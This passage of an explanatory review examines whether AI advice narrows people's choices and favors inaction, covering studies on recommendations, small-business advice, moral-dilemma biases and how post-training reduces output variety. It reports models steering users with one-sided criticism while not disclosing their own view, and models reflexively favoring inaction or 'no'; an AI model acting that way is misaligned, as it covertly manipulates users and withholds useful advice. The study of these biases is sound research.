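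Comparing Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, whose training data end in the same month, helps a little with that last problem. On 248 shared requests, their answers matched 95% of the time on whether to use an outside product, but only 80% of the time on the exact tool. Two models can evidently be trained on online opinion from the same period and still choose different tools, although a shared end date doesn't guarantee identical training data.

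AI agents working in existing projects seem to follow established practice. *A Study of Library Usage* examined changes that coding agents proposed to real software, and found that their choices matched the usual practice in each programming language. When the agents added new libraries, these were mostly for testing and development rather than for the product itself. That is usually appropriate in someone else's project, but it also means that an agent is unlikely to introduce a team to an unfamiliar library.

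### Films, books and Facebook pages

Liking an obscure film isn't a mistake in the way that choosing the wrong software can be, to some extent. If a model replaces that film with a blockbuster, it moves the person toward the popular choice without any obvious gain in quality. *The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) measured how far this happens when a model chooses on someone's behalf. The latest version of the paper contains two studies.

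The first used old Facebook data from 1,000 Americans. For each person, GPT-4o chose one page from each of 50 pairs. The person already followed both pages, but the model wasn't told this. A generic version of the model received no information about the person. A personalized version received their age, gender, ten other pages they followed and a 20-line profile based on their posts. Matz and colleagues compared the choices with a random pick from each pair.

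A set of choices counted as distinctive if few people in the data followed its pages. Eminem's page had 12,353 followers, for example, and Edith Piaf's had 69. Both versions of the model chose pages that were more popular than the random picks, but the differences were small (d = 0.21 for the generic version and 0.08 for the personalized one). The design probably limited the effect, because the model could only choose among things the person already liked.

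In the second study, which gave the model more freedom, Matz and colleagues built catalogs of 150 films, 150 books and 150 podcasts, both famous and obscure. A group of 348 people chose 10 to 15 items from each catalog, and GPT-5 mini then chose the same number for each person. In the personalized version, the model used a summary of the person's past messages to ChatGPT.

The two studies also measured the variety within each person's choices. One measure was how evenly the choices were spread over categories such as comedy and drama, much as Chen and colleagues measured the spread of research ideas. The other was how much the items differed from one another, based on followers' personalities for Facebook pages and on semantic distance for films, books and podcasts. The table gives each difference as Cohen's d, with a minus sign where the model's choices were less distinctive or less varied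 than the baseline.

| | Generic model | Personalized model |
|---|---|---|
| **Facebook pages (GPT-4o, compared with random picks)** | | |
| Distinctiveness | −0.21 | −0.08 |
| Spread over categories | −0.21 | −0.31 |
| Differences in character | +0.12 | −0.09 |
| **Films, books and podcasts (GPT-5 mini, compared with people's choices)** | | |
| Distinctiveness | −2.20 | +0.74 |
| Spread over categories | +0.29 | no clear difference |
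| Differences in character | +0.29 | −0.18 |

In the second study, the generic model's choices were far more popular than people's own. The effect is very large (d = 2.2), but the model received almost the same request for everyone, so its lists probably varied very little, which would increase d. Someone who asks for "the best films" from a chatbot that has no information about them can expect the same films as everyone else.

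The personalized model chose less popular items than people chose for themselves. On this point the second study did not replicate the first, although the paper's abstract describes it as a replication. A little information about a person was enough to reverse the tendency to choose popular titles. The drawback was modest, since the items were somewhat more alike in character but no less widely spread across categories.

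The more worrying result for people with unusual tastes is that those who had chosen obscure titles themselves were generally no more likely to get obscure titles from the personalized model. The model made everyone's list a little more unusual, whether or not they wanted that. It did better when it could see what a person had already chosen in the same catalog, but those lists were less distinctive and less varied.

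The study also tested what happens when ChatGPT only advises and people make the choice themselves. People browsed the catalogs in random order, in an order set by a generic ChatGPT, or in an order set by a personalized one. All 150 items remained available. The order made almost no difference to how distinctive or varied their choices were, and the big shift toward popular titles appeared only when the model chose alone. A ranked catalog is a fairly weak form of advice, though, and a chatbot that argues for a film might have more influence.

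### What business owners do with the advice

Business owners can't easily skip an adviser's poor suggestions, because it isn't obvious which ones are poor. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with 640 owners of small businesses in Kenya, such as fast-food outlets, poultry farms and internet cafes. Half could message an adviser built on GPT-4 through WhatsApp, and it answered each question with three to five suggestions. The other half got a standard business guide.

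On average, the adviser made no clear difference to revenues and profits (an estimated effect of 0.05 standard deviations, with a plausible range from −0.06 to 0.16). But owners whose businesses had been doing worse than the median before the experiment did nearly 10% worse because of the adviser. Those above the median may have done about 15% better, although that estimate is less certain.

The published version of the study by Otis and colleagues, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that the split between owners lay in which suggestions they carried out, and that their questions and the advice they got didn't seem to account for it. Otis and colleagues had first thought that the weaker owners had asked for help with harder problems, but they dropped this explanation before publication.

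In *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the researchers report that every owner received both generic suggestions, such as lowering prices or advertising more, and suggestions that fit their business. The weaker owners were more likely to act on the generic ones, which often cut their margins or raised their costs without bringing in enough new customers. Among the stronger owners, one with an internet cafe started renting out gaming accessories, and one with a car wash began selling cold sodas to waiting customers.

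Selling cold sodas at a car wash is not a new idea, but it may have been new to that street. GPT-4 did not withhold such ideas from anyone, but some owners chose the standard suggestion from the same list instead. This is milder steering than leaving the idea off the list, and the owner's own judgment plays a large part in it. Some of the weaker owners might have cut their prices without any advice, but the comparison with the control group suggests that the adviser made matters worse.

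The advice to cut prices seems inconsistent with the strategy study, in which models treated competing on price as outdated. Models may give whatever advice is typical for the kind of person asking. GPT-4 was instructed to advise small Kenyan businesses, and lowering prices is textbook advice for a small shop, whereas the textbook answer to a boardroom dilemma is to stand out from competitors. If so, AI doesn't favor a fixed set of strategies, and an owner could get more unusual advice by describing the business in more detail.

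The result also reverses the pattern in Doshi and Hauser's writing experiment, where the least creative writers gained the most. A writer can use a suggested plot almost unchanged, but an owner has to work out whether a suggestion suits the business and then find the money and time to carry it out. The owners who most need advice may be the least able to do that.

*Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), a review of the research, describes a field experiment by Sun and colleagues (2025) at a technology consulting firm. AI raised people's creativity on average, with a larger gain for those who were better at monitoring their own thinking. They may have been quicker to notice when an AI suggestion added nothing.

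The review also warns that AI can make each founder more creative but different founders' ideas more alike, much as in the experiments on stories. It cites an argument by Hunt and Kurdoglu (2025) that AI filters out unusual business ideas and steers founders toward the same opportunities. The Kenyan experiment suggests that founders do some of this filtering themselves, after the model has answered. A founder could receive four ordinary ideas and one strange one, and drop the strange one because the other four sound like what a business adviser would say.

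## Does AI favor leaving things as they are in policy and moral questions?

Models giving business advice often recommend whatever is in fashion, even when that means large changes. In moral dilemmas, four widely used models from around 2024 favored inaction more strongly than people did. It is less clear whether newer models still do. On public policy, some models mostly support the user's existing view, and researchers have hardly tested whether any models favor cautious policies over radical ones.

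### A preference for doing nothing

Omission bias means judging harm from acting as worse than equal harm from not acting. A parent with this bias might refuse a vaccine because of a small risk of side effects, even though the disease is at least as dangerous.

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested whether language models share this bias. They gave 22 dilemmas to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. Thirteen were moral dilemmas on subjects such as assisted dying and whistleblowing. The other nine, such as whether to save water during a drought, set self-interest against the common good.

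The models usually endorsed inaction in the moral dilemmas, and did so more than people. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports that this held whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule, so rule-following alone doesn't explain it. For example, when asked about legalizing a controversial practice that would benefit public health, the models were more likely than people to advise keeping the law as it was.

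Two more experiments, with 474 and 491 people, found the same tendency. The second used everyday conflicts adapted from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people ask strangers to judge their behavior. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that the models made the altruistic choice 99.25% of the time on average when it meant doing nothing, such as staying in a worthwhile job, but about half the time when it required action. People made it about half the time in both cases.

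The models also tended to answer "no". Cheung and colleagues asked both about doing something and about not doing it. The difference between the "yes" and "no" versions averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 for the models. With a bias like that, a nurse may be told "no" whether she asks "Should I report my colleague?" or "Should I keep quiet?", so the advice she gets would depend on how she words the question. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models leaned toward "no", whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing.

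To find out where the biases came from, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the chat assistant built from it, and Centaur, which had further training on data from psychology experiments. Only the assistant showed strong biases toward inaction and toward "no", which suggests that something in its post-training caused them. However, this is only one family of models. Base models also answer questions unreliably, so erratic answers could have hidden a bias in the base model. Centaur's result makes that less likely, because Centaur had learned to respond to experiments of this kind.

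### Three biases that can give the same answer

A preference for inaction is different from a preference for the status quo, because keeping things as they are sometimes requires action. Many laws, for example, expire on a set date unless legislators renew them. Suppose a city caps rents and a councillor asks a model how to vote on the cap. The table shows what a model with only one of these two biases would recommend.

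| Situation and question | Status quo bias | Omission bias | Bias toward "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cap stays unless the council repeals it. "Should we repeal it?" | Keep the cap | Keep the cap | Keep the cap |
| The cap expires unless the council renews it. "Should we renew it?" | Keep the cap | Let it expire | Let it expire |
| The cap expires unless the council renews it. "Should we let it expire?" | Keep the cap | Let it expire | Keep the cap |

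The first question can't distinguish the three biases. The second separates status quo bias from the other two, and the third separates omission bias from a habit of saying "no". A model that recommends keeping the cap every time might also just favor rent caps as a policy. To rule that out, a tester would have to ask about a similar city with no cap, the kind of swap Samuelson and Zeckhauser used. *CogBias* (2026) credits Ritov and Baron with experimentally separating status quo bias from omission bias in people in 1992.

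The wind farm prompts that ScholarPeer described have the same problem as the first question. A chatbot opposed both introducing a rule and repealing it, which could reflect status quo bias, but a tendency to favor inaction or answer "no" would have produced the same pair of answers.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, built 218 pairs of scenarios to distinguish a preference for inaction from a preference for its outcome. In one pair, a friend could put down a badly injured deer. In the first version, the friend is waiting for an instruction, and the model is asked whether to give it. In the second, the friend will go ahead unless someone intervenes, and the model is asked whether to do so. A model that answers "no" both times leaves the deer alive in the first version and lets it die in the second, so it can't be expressing a consistent view about whether the deer should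 be killed.

The share of pairs in which a model chose inaction both times ranged from 55% for Gemma 3 12B to 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Larger models did so less often than smaller ones from the same family. For Llama 3.1, the share was 49% for the small version and 11% for the large one. Random choice would produce inaction both times in 25% of pairs and action both times in another 25%. Seven of the eight models chose inaction both times more often than action both times, so they favored inaction beyond what random choice would explain. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the exception, choosing action both times in 23% of pairs.

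These percentages probably overstate how often the problem comes up. Lee and colleagues had a model answer each scenario as five kinds of moral philosopher and kept only the scenarios where the answers conflicted. The average share was 30% in those scenarios, but about 17% in a random sample of all their scenarios. Also, "no" always meant inaction in these questions, so a model that just preferred the word "no" would have scored as biased toward inaction.

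### Do newer models still say "no"?

In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) put 20 moral dilemmas to ten recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models in more than 1.35 million trials, varying the wording, the order of the options and the labels for the answers. These variations let Huang separate the effects of a bias toward the word "no", a bias toward whichever option comes last, and a real preference for rejecting what the question proposes.

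With extended reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest apparent bias toward "no", at −0.91 on a scale from −1 to +1. The word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this and the order of the options for −0.21. Once Huang balanced out both effects, the model had no clear preference for rejection. GPT-5.6 Luna had almost no apparent bias, but it tended to agree with whatever the question stated, whether that was approving or opposing (+0.42). Claude Sonnet 5 did the same to a lesser degree (+0.26).

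Recent models therefore don't generally show the lean toward "no" that Cheung and colleagues found in 2024 models, and a few of the newest lean toward "yes". But Huang didn't test for omission bias, so these models may still favor inaction.

Someone who wants advice can avoid much of this by asking an open question instead of a yes-or-no one. When Huang let the models answer in their own words, they committed to a decision in 97.5% of replies, and those decisions largely agreed with the models' numerical ratings of each option. The councillor would do better to ask "What should we do about the rent cap?" than "Should we repeal it?"

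### Advice on whether to leave

Most of the dilemmas in these tests come from experimenters, but *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) used real ones from 11,565 posts on a Reddit forum for relationship advice. For each post, it compared replies from four small, cheap models with the comment that had received the most votes.

In one post, a woman's partner tracked her location and restricted her friendships. The top comment began, "This is textbook abuse. Leave." A model's reply included the question of whether she had tried an open conversation about how his behavior made her feel.

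Van Nuenen measured this across thousands of replies by counting words and phrases associated with leaving, such as "break up" and "walk away", and with staying, such as "communicate" and "compromise". The leave ratio is the number of leaving words divided by the total of both kinds. The second column covers 153 posts where at least 70% of the qualifying comments used the language of leaving.

| | All posts | Posts where most commenters favored leaving |
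|---|---|---|
| Top Reddit comment | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.20 | 0.34 |

Even in the 891 posts where all four models classified the problem as harmful, their average leave ratio was only 0.39, compared with 0.64 for the top comments.

van Nuenen concludes that the models hold back however clear the case is, but the table only partly supports this. Every model's ratio rose by 0.14 to 0.20 in the clearer cases, so the models did respond to them. The gap also had to grow to some extent, because van Nuenen chose those posts by how much the commenters wrote about leaving. And the ratio is crude, since a reply that tells someone to "communicate" a decision to "break up" counts equally for both sides.

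The choice of forum matters even more. Its voters reward blunt, confident answers, and its commenters hear one side of the story and don't live with the consequences. Van Nuenen chose it as an extreme case for that reason, so a friend or a counselor might well have given advice closer to the models'. "Leave" is also the conventional advice on this forum, so the models were going against local convention when they favored a smaller change to the existing relationship.

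The models gave blunter advice when van Nuenen told them to answer as a commenter on the forum would, and the gap in recommending a breakup shrank by 38%. Their caution is therefore at least partly a default, and van Nuenen suspects that safety training contributes to it.

### Whose view does policy advice reflect?

A model's own lean matters less if it mostly agrees with the user. *Advising or Convincing?* measured both influences by putting 220 contested questions, 50 of them on public policy, to six models. Each model first had to choose between two opposing positions, which established its own side. Then, in fresh conversations, it received the same question in three other forms:

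- **Advocacy:** the user asks for the strongest argument for one position.
- **Hypothetical:** the user describes a question that somebody has put to them, says which way they lean, and asks for help thinking it through.
- **Advice:** the user does the same, but the decision is their own.

Two other models scored every reply from −4 to +4, and the researchers arranged the scores so that a positive number meant support for the tested model's own side. Say a reply scores *a* when the user agrees with the model and *b* when the user disagrees:

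- influence of the model's view = (*a* + *b*) / 2
- influence of the user's view = (*a* − *b*) / 2

If a model scores +4 with a user who agrees and +2 with one who disagrees, its own view accounts for 3 points and the user's shifts the score by only 1 in either direction.

All six models could argue for either position at close to full strength when asked to. They behaved very differently when the user wanted help thinking. These are the averages for the policy questions in the hypothetical form:

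| | Influence of model's view | Influence of user's view | Replies with no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 88% |

The first three models mostly followed the user's view, so someone with a radical proposal would probably get as much support from them as someone who wanted nothing to change. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B rarely reached a verdict, though for different reasons. When forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Sonnet on only 4%.

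Grok 4.6 argued for its own view the most. On canceling student debt, all its replies began with "No", whichever way the user leaned. Overall, though, the user's view influenced Grok's replies almost as much as its own view did. Its replies averaged about +2.9 for users who agreed with it and about +0.1, close to neutral, for users who didn't.

In the hypothetical form, across all five topics, 85% of the replies that argued one-sidedly against the user's position did not disclose that the model had its own view. Sonnet's critical replies disclosed a view most often, in 42% of cases. The models criticized the user's position in this way in 46% of replies when it conflicted with their own, and in 16% when it matched. Users therefore could not easily tell that the criticism depended partly on the model's view.

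The researchers found undisclosed steering, but they didn't record which position was already in force on each question, so their results don't show whether the steering favors the status quo. Grok's opposition to canceling student debt favors existing policy in the United States, but one question is little evidence of a general pattern. Someone could look for one by labeling the existing policy in each of the 50 questions and reanalyzing the same replies.

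### Do models prefer modest reforms to radical ones?

Very few studies have directly tested whether AI favors leaving things as they are. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) looks at how GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok divide social budgets for Spain and Germany. None of the earlier studies it reviews on models and politics examined models as decision-makers on urgent social policy. The wind farm prompts come closest to a direct test, but they compare having a rule with not having it, rather than a small reform with a large one.

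The University of Waterloo study found that chatbots recommended electric cars less often than buyers chose them. This is relevant to policy because governments are trying to encourage people to switch to electric cars. But the finding concerns a consumer's choice, and a model could give cautious advice about one family's car and still recommend an ambitious climate law.

A good test would separate how radical a policy is from whether it is a good idea. One way is to use policies that are radical in one country and routine in another. Compulsory voting would be a huge change in the United States, but Australia has had it for federal elections since the 1920s. A tester could ask a model to advise an American politician on introducing it and an Australian one on abolishing it. If the model advised against both, and did the same for many other policies, the pattern would be hard to explain by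 the policies' merits alone. The tester would also need to vary the question so that keeping the current law sometimes required a vote, as with the rent cap.

So far, the claim that AI favors incremental or consensus policies is mostly an extrapolation from moral dilemmas and consumer choices. The mixed results in *Advising or Convincing?* are a good reason to doubt that the claim holds for every model.

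### Does the advice change what people think?

Cheung and colleagues didn't study how people respond to the models' advice. Maier, a co-author, told Dolan that it is "still an open question" how far the biases sway people's judgments.

People also have a status quo bias themselves. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, had 1,100 people discuss their preferences with a chatbot, which then presented one of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's scenarios. The chatbot followed a script and gave no advice. In the scenario about a highway safety budget, 23% of people chose to spend 60% on car safety and 40% on road safety when neither option was in place. The share was 51% when that split was the current policy and 14% when the alternative was the current policy. Making the earlier conversation harder, by adding sums and details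 to remember, made no significant difference.

A scenario about academic jobs showed a smaller effect in the same direction. For the third scenario, on investments, Pilli and Nallur report no significant effect, but the counts in their table suggest a large one, with 78% of people choosing the riskier investment when they already held it and 26% when they held the other. The reported result and the counts can't both be right, so it is safer to leave that scenario out.

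Pilli and Nallur then asked GPT models to predict what each participant would choose. In the job scenario, GPT-4.1 exaggerated the bias, with an effect of about 2.8 on a measure that can't exceed 3.1, compared with about 0.5 for people. Predicting a person's choice is different from advising them, but GPT-4.1 also favored the status quo when given only the scenario, with no person to imitate.

If people already lean toward the current arrangement, a model can strengthen that lean by following the user's view, even if it has no bias of its own. Three of the six models in *Advising or Convincing?* followed the user on policy.

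A model's own leaning can also influence people's views, though the evidence is mixed. *Advising or Convincing?* cites two studies in which a model's advice changed people's judgments even when they knew it came from a bot. In one of them, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) found that ChatGPT's moral advice influenced users even though it was inconsistent. The paper also cites research on ordinary conversations in which nobody had steered the model toward a view, and there the effect could be too small to detect.

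An AI's lean toward the status quo probably matters more when someone asks for a recommendation than when a topic comes up in passing. A councillor who asks how to vote on a rent cap, for example, will read an argument about that exact decision. Someone who asks because they can't decide may also be easier to sway than someone with a firm opinion, and if the AI advises waiting, they may never find out whether acting would have been better.

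## How does training make typical answers more likely?

Models repeat themselves largely because of post-training. Pretraining makes common answers likely but still allows rare ones. Post-training makes the rare ones much less likely, partly because raters tend to prefer familiar text and partly because developers train models to imitate a few other models. Users and developers can restore much of the variety. But a model that rarely proposes unusual ideas won't necessarily reject a user's.

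### Does a model give the average answer?

A base language model tends to give each answer about as often as it appeared in the text it read, although people often say that it returns the average. Suppose half of all dental software companies charge $50 a month and the other half charge $450. A base model that had read all their websites would complete a sentence about the price with $50 about half the time and $450 about half the time. It would hardly ever write the average, $250, which no company charges.

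In pretraining, the penalty for each token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose 60% of the texts that raise some question give answer A, 30% give B and 10% give C. A model that assigns exactly those probabilities gets an average penalty of 0.90 (using natural logarithms). A model that assigns 98% to A and 1% to each of the others gets 1.85, because its penalty is large whenever B or C turns up. Matching the real frequencies gives the lowest average penalty, so a good base model favors A but still answers C about one time in ten.

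In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) argue that pretraining is partly to blame, because it pools everyone's knowledge into one distribution, whereas each person knows only a small, peculiar part of what humanity knows. But pooling alone wouldn't make answers uniform. If one person in ten would answer C, a random draw from the pool gives C as often as asking a random person does, so rare answers disappear only if something else makes common answers more likely.

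### What preference training does to the odds

Training on human preferences can do that. In its standard form, it looks for the model that maximizes

expected r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where:

- **x** is the user's request and **y** is a possible answer.
- **π_ref(y | x)** is the probability that the reference model, meaning the model before this stage, gives answer y to request x.
- **π(y | x)** is the same probability for the model in training.
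- **r(x, y)** is the reward, a score that stands for how much raters would like the answer.
- **KL(π ‖ π_ref)** is the divergence between the two models, which is the average of log(π / π_ref) over the new model's answers. It is zero if the models are identical and positive otherwise.
- **β** is a positive number that sets how strongly training penalizes moving away from the reference model.

The solution takes only a few steps. Define a new set of probabilities, π_opt, by multiplying each π_ref(y | x) by exp(r(x, y)/β) and dividing by a constant Z so that they add up to one. Substituting this into the objective turns it into β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π_opt). Training can't change the first part, and the second is at its best when the divergence is zero. The ideal trained model is therefore π_opt itself:

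π_opt(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

Now suppose raters like an answer partly for its merits and partly because it sounds familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, write this as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the answer's real usefulness, α is the strength of the raters' typicality bias, and ε is a term that depends only on the request and so cancels out. The reference model's own probability serves as the measure of familiarity. Since exp((α/β) log π_ref) equals π_ref^(α/β), the result is

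π_opt(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(x, y)/β)

If the three answers from before are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them and drops out. With α = β, the exponent is 2, so training squares each probability and rescales the results:

| Answer | Before training | Squared | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

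After training, two people who ask separately get the same answer 65% of the time instead of 46%. Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would have had the same effect. If raters had no typicality bias (α = 0), the probabilities would have stayed at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

An unusual answer can still be more likely than a typical one if it is better, but the bias increases how much better it must be. Without the bias, C needs a true reward about 1.8β higher than A's to appear as often as A (β × ln 6). With the bias at α = β, it needs a true reward about 3.6β higher.

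Disagreement among raters can also narrow a model's answers, even if nobody has a typicality bias. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a subscription and 40% prefer payment by results, and the reference model suggests each equally often. A standard reward model then scores the subscription about 0.41 higher, the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4. If β is 0.1, the trained model suggests the subscription nearly 60 times as often as payment by results, or about 98% of the time. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) cites earlier work in which a single reward amplified a majority preference in this way until it was almost totally dominant.

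### Do raters really prefer familiar text?

Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a public dataset in which raters scored answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt that had equal correctness scores. The answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness score. Their estimates of α were 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. This means that an answer's chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points as its advantage in typicality went from one standard deviation below the mean to one above.

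We can't use those values of α directly in the formula, because Zhang and colleagues averaged the log probability over the tokens in each answer, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. The estimates show that the bias exists and is in the expected direction, but not how much it narrows the range of a given model's answers.

On four other preference datasets, five smaller base models assigned the preferred answer a higher probability in roughly 54% to 62% of pairs. This evidence is weaker because the comparisons did not adjust for correctness, and in one dataset the ratings came from GPT-4 rather than people.

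Even when two answers are equally correct, the one with more familiar text is often clearer, and a rater who finds it more helpful for that reason isn't biased. The measure also captures wording as much as ideas. A description of payment by results in smooth business English might count as typical, while an ordinary subscription plan in clumsy prose might not. So there is fairly good evidence that raters prefer familiar-sounding text, but only indirect evidence that they prefer familiar ideas.

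### Which stage of training removes the variety?

An early comparison suggested that preference training makes a model's answers less varied. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) took a Llama model that had learned to summarize Reddit posts from examples, then gave it preference training with a reward model. For each of 500 posts, they collected 16 summaries from the model before and after this step. The later summaries were much more alike in wording and meaning.

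Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful difference when the models followed general instructions, though they suspected their measures didn't suit longer answers. They also raised β, which should have kept the trained model closer to its more varied starting point, but variety fell. The formula describes an ideal end point, and real training evidently doesn't always match it.

Their comparison started after the model had learned from example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning, so it couldn't show what that step had done. Later work suggests that this step can reduce variety more than preference training does. Zhang and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model continue poems at different stages of training, and measured the average semantic distance between its continuations. It was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference training.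 More than two-thirds of the drop came before preference training, which fits poorly with the paper's claim that typicality bias in preference data is a central cause.

Karouzos and colleagues made the most detailed comparison. They used Olmo 3, a family of small open models whose developers released a copy from every stage of training, and collected 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, from summaries and code to stories and contested moral topics. The table shows how much of the base model's semantic variety each stage removed or restored, averaged over the tasks.

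| Stage | Reasoning model | Ordinary assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62% | −38% |
| Preference training | −4% | −23% |
| Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results | +4% | −5% |
| **Variety left** | **38%** | **34%** |

Other versions of the model went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning and kept 93% of the variety on average. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't necessarily narrow a model much.

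The 62% loss most likely comes from the source of the examples. The reasoning model learned from about 2.3 million worked answers written by only two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The assistant started from that narrowed model but recovered some variety after learning from a broader set of examples. The two sets of examples also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of their source. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 had also gone through their own post-training and may have passed on some typicality bias.

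Supervised fine-tuning doesn't always make a model's answers less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that answers can be either less or more varied than the data they should match, and that fine-tuning can bring them closer to the right level of variety in both cases.

Some of the lost variety had no value because it consisted of wrong answers. On grade-school math problems, the Olmo base model got 56% of its attempts right, and the finished reasoning model got 93%. The trade-off is harder for stories. Sixteen stories from the base model contained the equivalent of 6.9 distinct ones, compared with about 2.6 for either finished model, yet an AI judge preferred the finished models' stories in more than 97% of comparisons. Those stories also used a more varied vocabulary even though their content was more alike, so a reader who sees one might not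 suspect how similar the next one is.

The loss was largest where people disagree most. On a set of prompts about contested values, the reasoning model's variety fell by 78%.

Post-training can even stop a model from choosing randomly when it is supposed to. In a test reported in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model should have answered "5" 70% of the time and "4" otherwise, but it answered "5" in all 200 attempts. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which covers recent models including Gemini 3.1 and Claude 4.6, found that most of them preferred the option labeled C when the labels meant nothing.

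### Asking for several answers

Deng and colleagues raised GPT-4o's temperature, but its product ideas remained less varied than people's. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* found that changing the sampling settings or the prompt did not restore enough variety in book reviews and code. Rewording the question also often failed in the tests of strategy advice.

Zhang and colleagues had more success by changing the request. Their method, verbalized sampling, replaces "tell me a joke about coffee" with a request for five jokes and the probability of each. The idea is that even when a model always gives its most typical response, that response depends on the request. Such a model produces California or Texas again and again when asked to name a US state, but its typical response to a request for a set of states with probabilities is a varied list. The probabilities Claude Sonnet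 4 gave for the states closely matched how often each state's name appears in a large collection of pretraining text.

In creative writing, the method made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied by semantic distance. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| | One answer at a time | A list | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
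| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a list produced nearly all of the gain. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also casts doubt on whether asking for probabilities is necessary. When GPT-4o could give up to 50 answers to simple questions, it covered 90% of the possibilities with an ordinary request for all the answers and 84% with a version that asked for probabilities. For a small Llama model, the figures were 89% and 90%.

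Verbalized sampling takes more compute, because the model has to write several answers instead of one. It also lowered quality somewhat in smaller models. The larger models tested, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, lost less quality, and a version that told the model to think first improved their quality. These models are now old, and the trend suggests that stronger ones would do better with it.

The dental software founder could therefore ask for twenty ways to charge clinics, or for five to which the model assigns a low probability. A low probability means the answer is unusual, not that the plan would probably fail. The founder still has to choose, and a varied list helps little if they pick the most familiar item, as the weaker business owners in Kenya tended to.

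### Giving the model a persona

A user can also tell the model to answer as a particular kind of person. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (Wan and Kalman, 2025) uses this approach to revisit Doshi and Hauser's experiment, in which every aided writer got story ideas from the same prompt. Wan and Kalman created ten personas with different backgrounds and ways of thinking, such as a comedy-loving technophile from the Caribbean, and had GPT-4o write 30 plots as each one.

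On a scale where 100 means identical, plots by different personas had an average similarity of 82.9, plots by the same persona 87.4, and plots from the original prompt 91.0. The 91.0 isn't quite comparable, because those plots came from GPT-4 instead of GPT-4o, and from 30 separate requests instead of one request for a list. More importantly, the stories people wrote with the personas' plots were, as a set, about as varied as the stories people wrote alone. At least some of the convergence that Doshi and Hauser found seems to come from giving everyone the same kind of help.

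Giving a model a persona can reduce the variety of its ideas as well as increase it. Deng and colleagues had GPT-4o propose ten fitness products per session, one after another. Personas of ordinary people, such as a college student who loves Zumba, made the ideas differ more between sessions. But the ideas within each session became more alike, because the persona's tastes influenced all ten.

They countered this with a three-step prompt that had the model write short titles, revise them to be more different from one another, and then develop them into full ideas. With both personas and the three steps, GPT-4o's ideas were more varied than people's. Deng and colleagues repeated the experiments with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol to check whether the conclusions depended on GPT-4o.

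The researchers measured variety by sorting ideas by content, because semantic distance can mislead. A smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope scored as much more alike on semantic distance than two people's nearly identical advice to eat fruit. Some earlier studies may therefore have exaggerated how much more varied people's ideas are than AI's.

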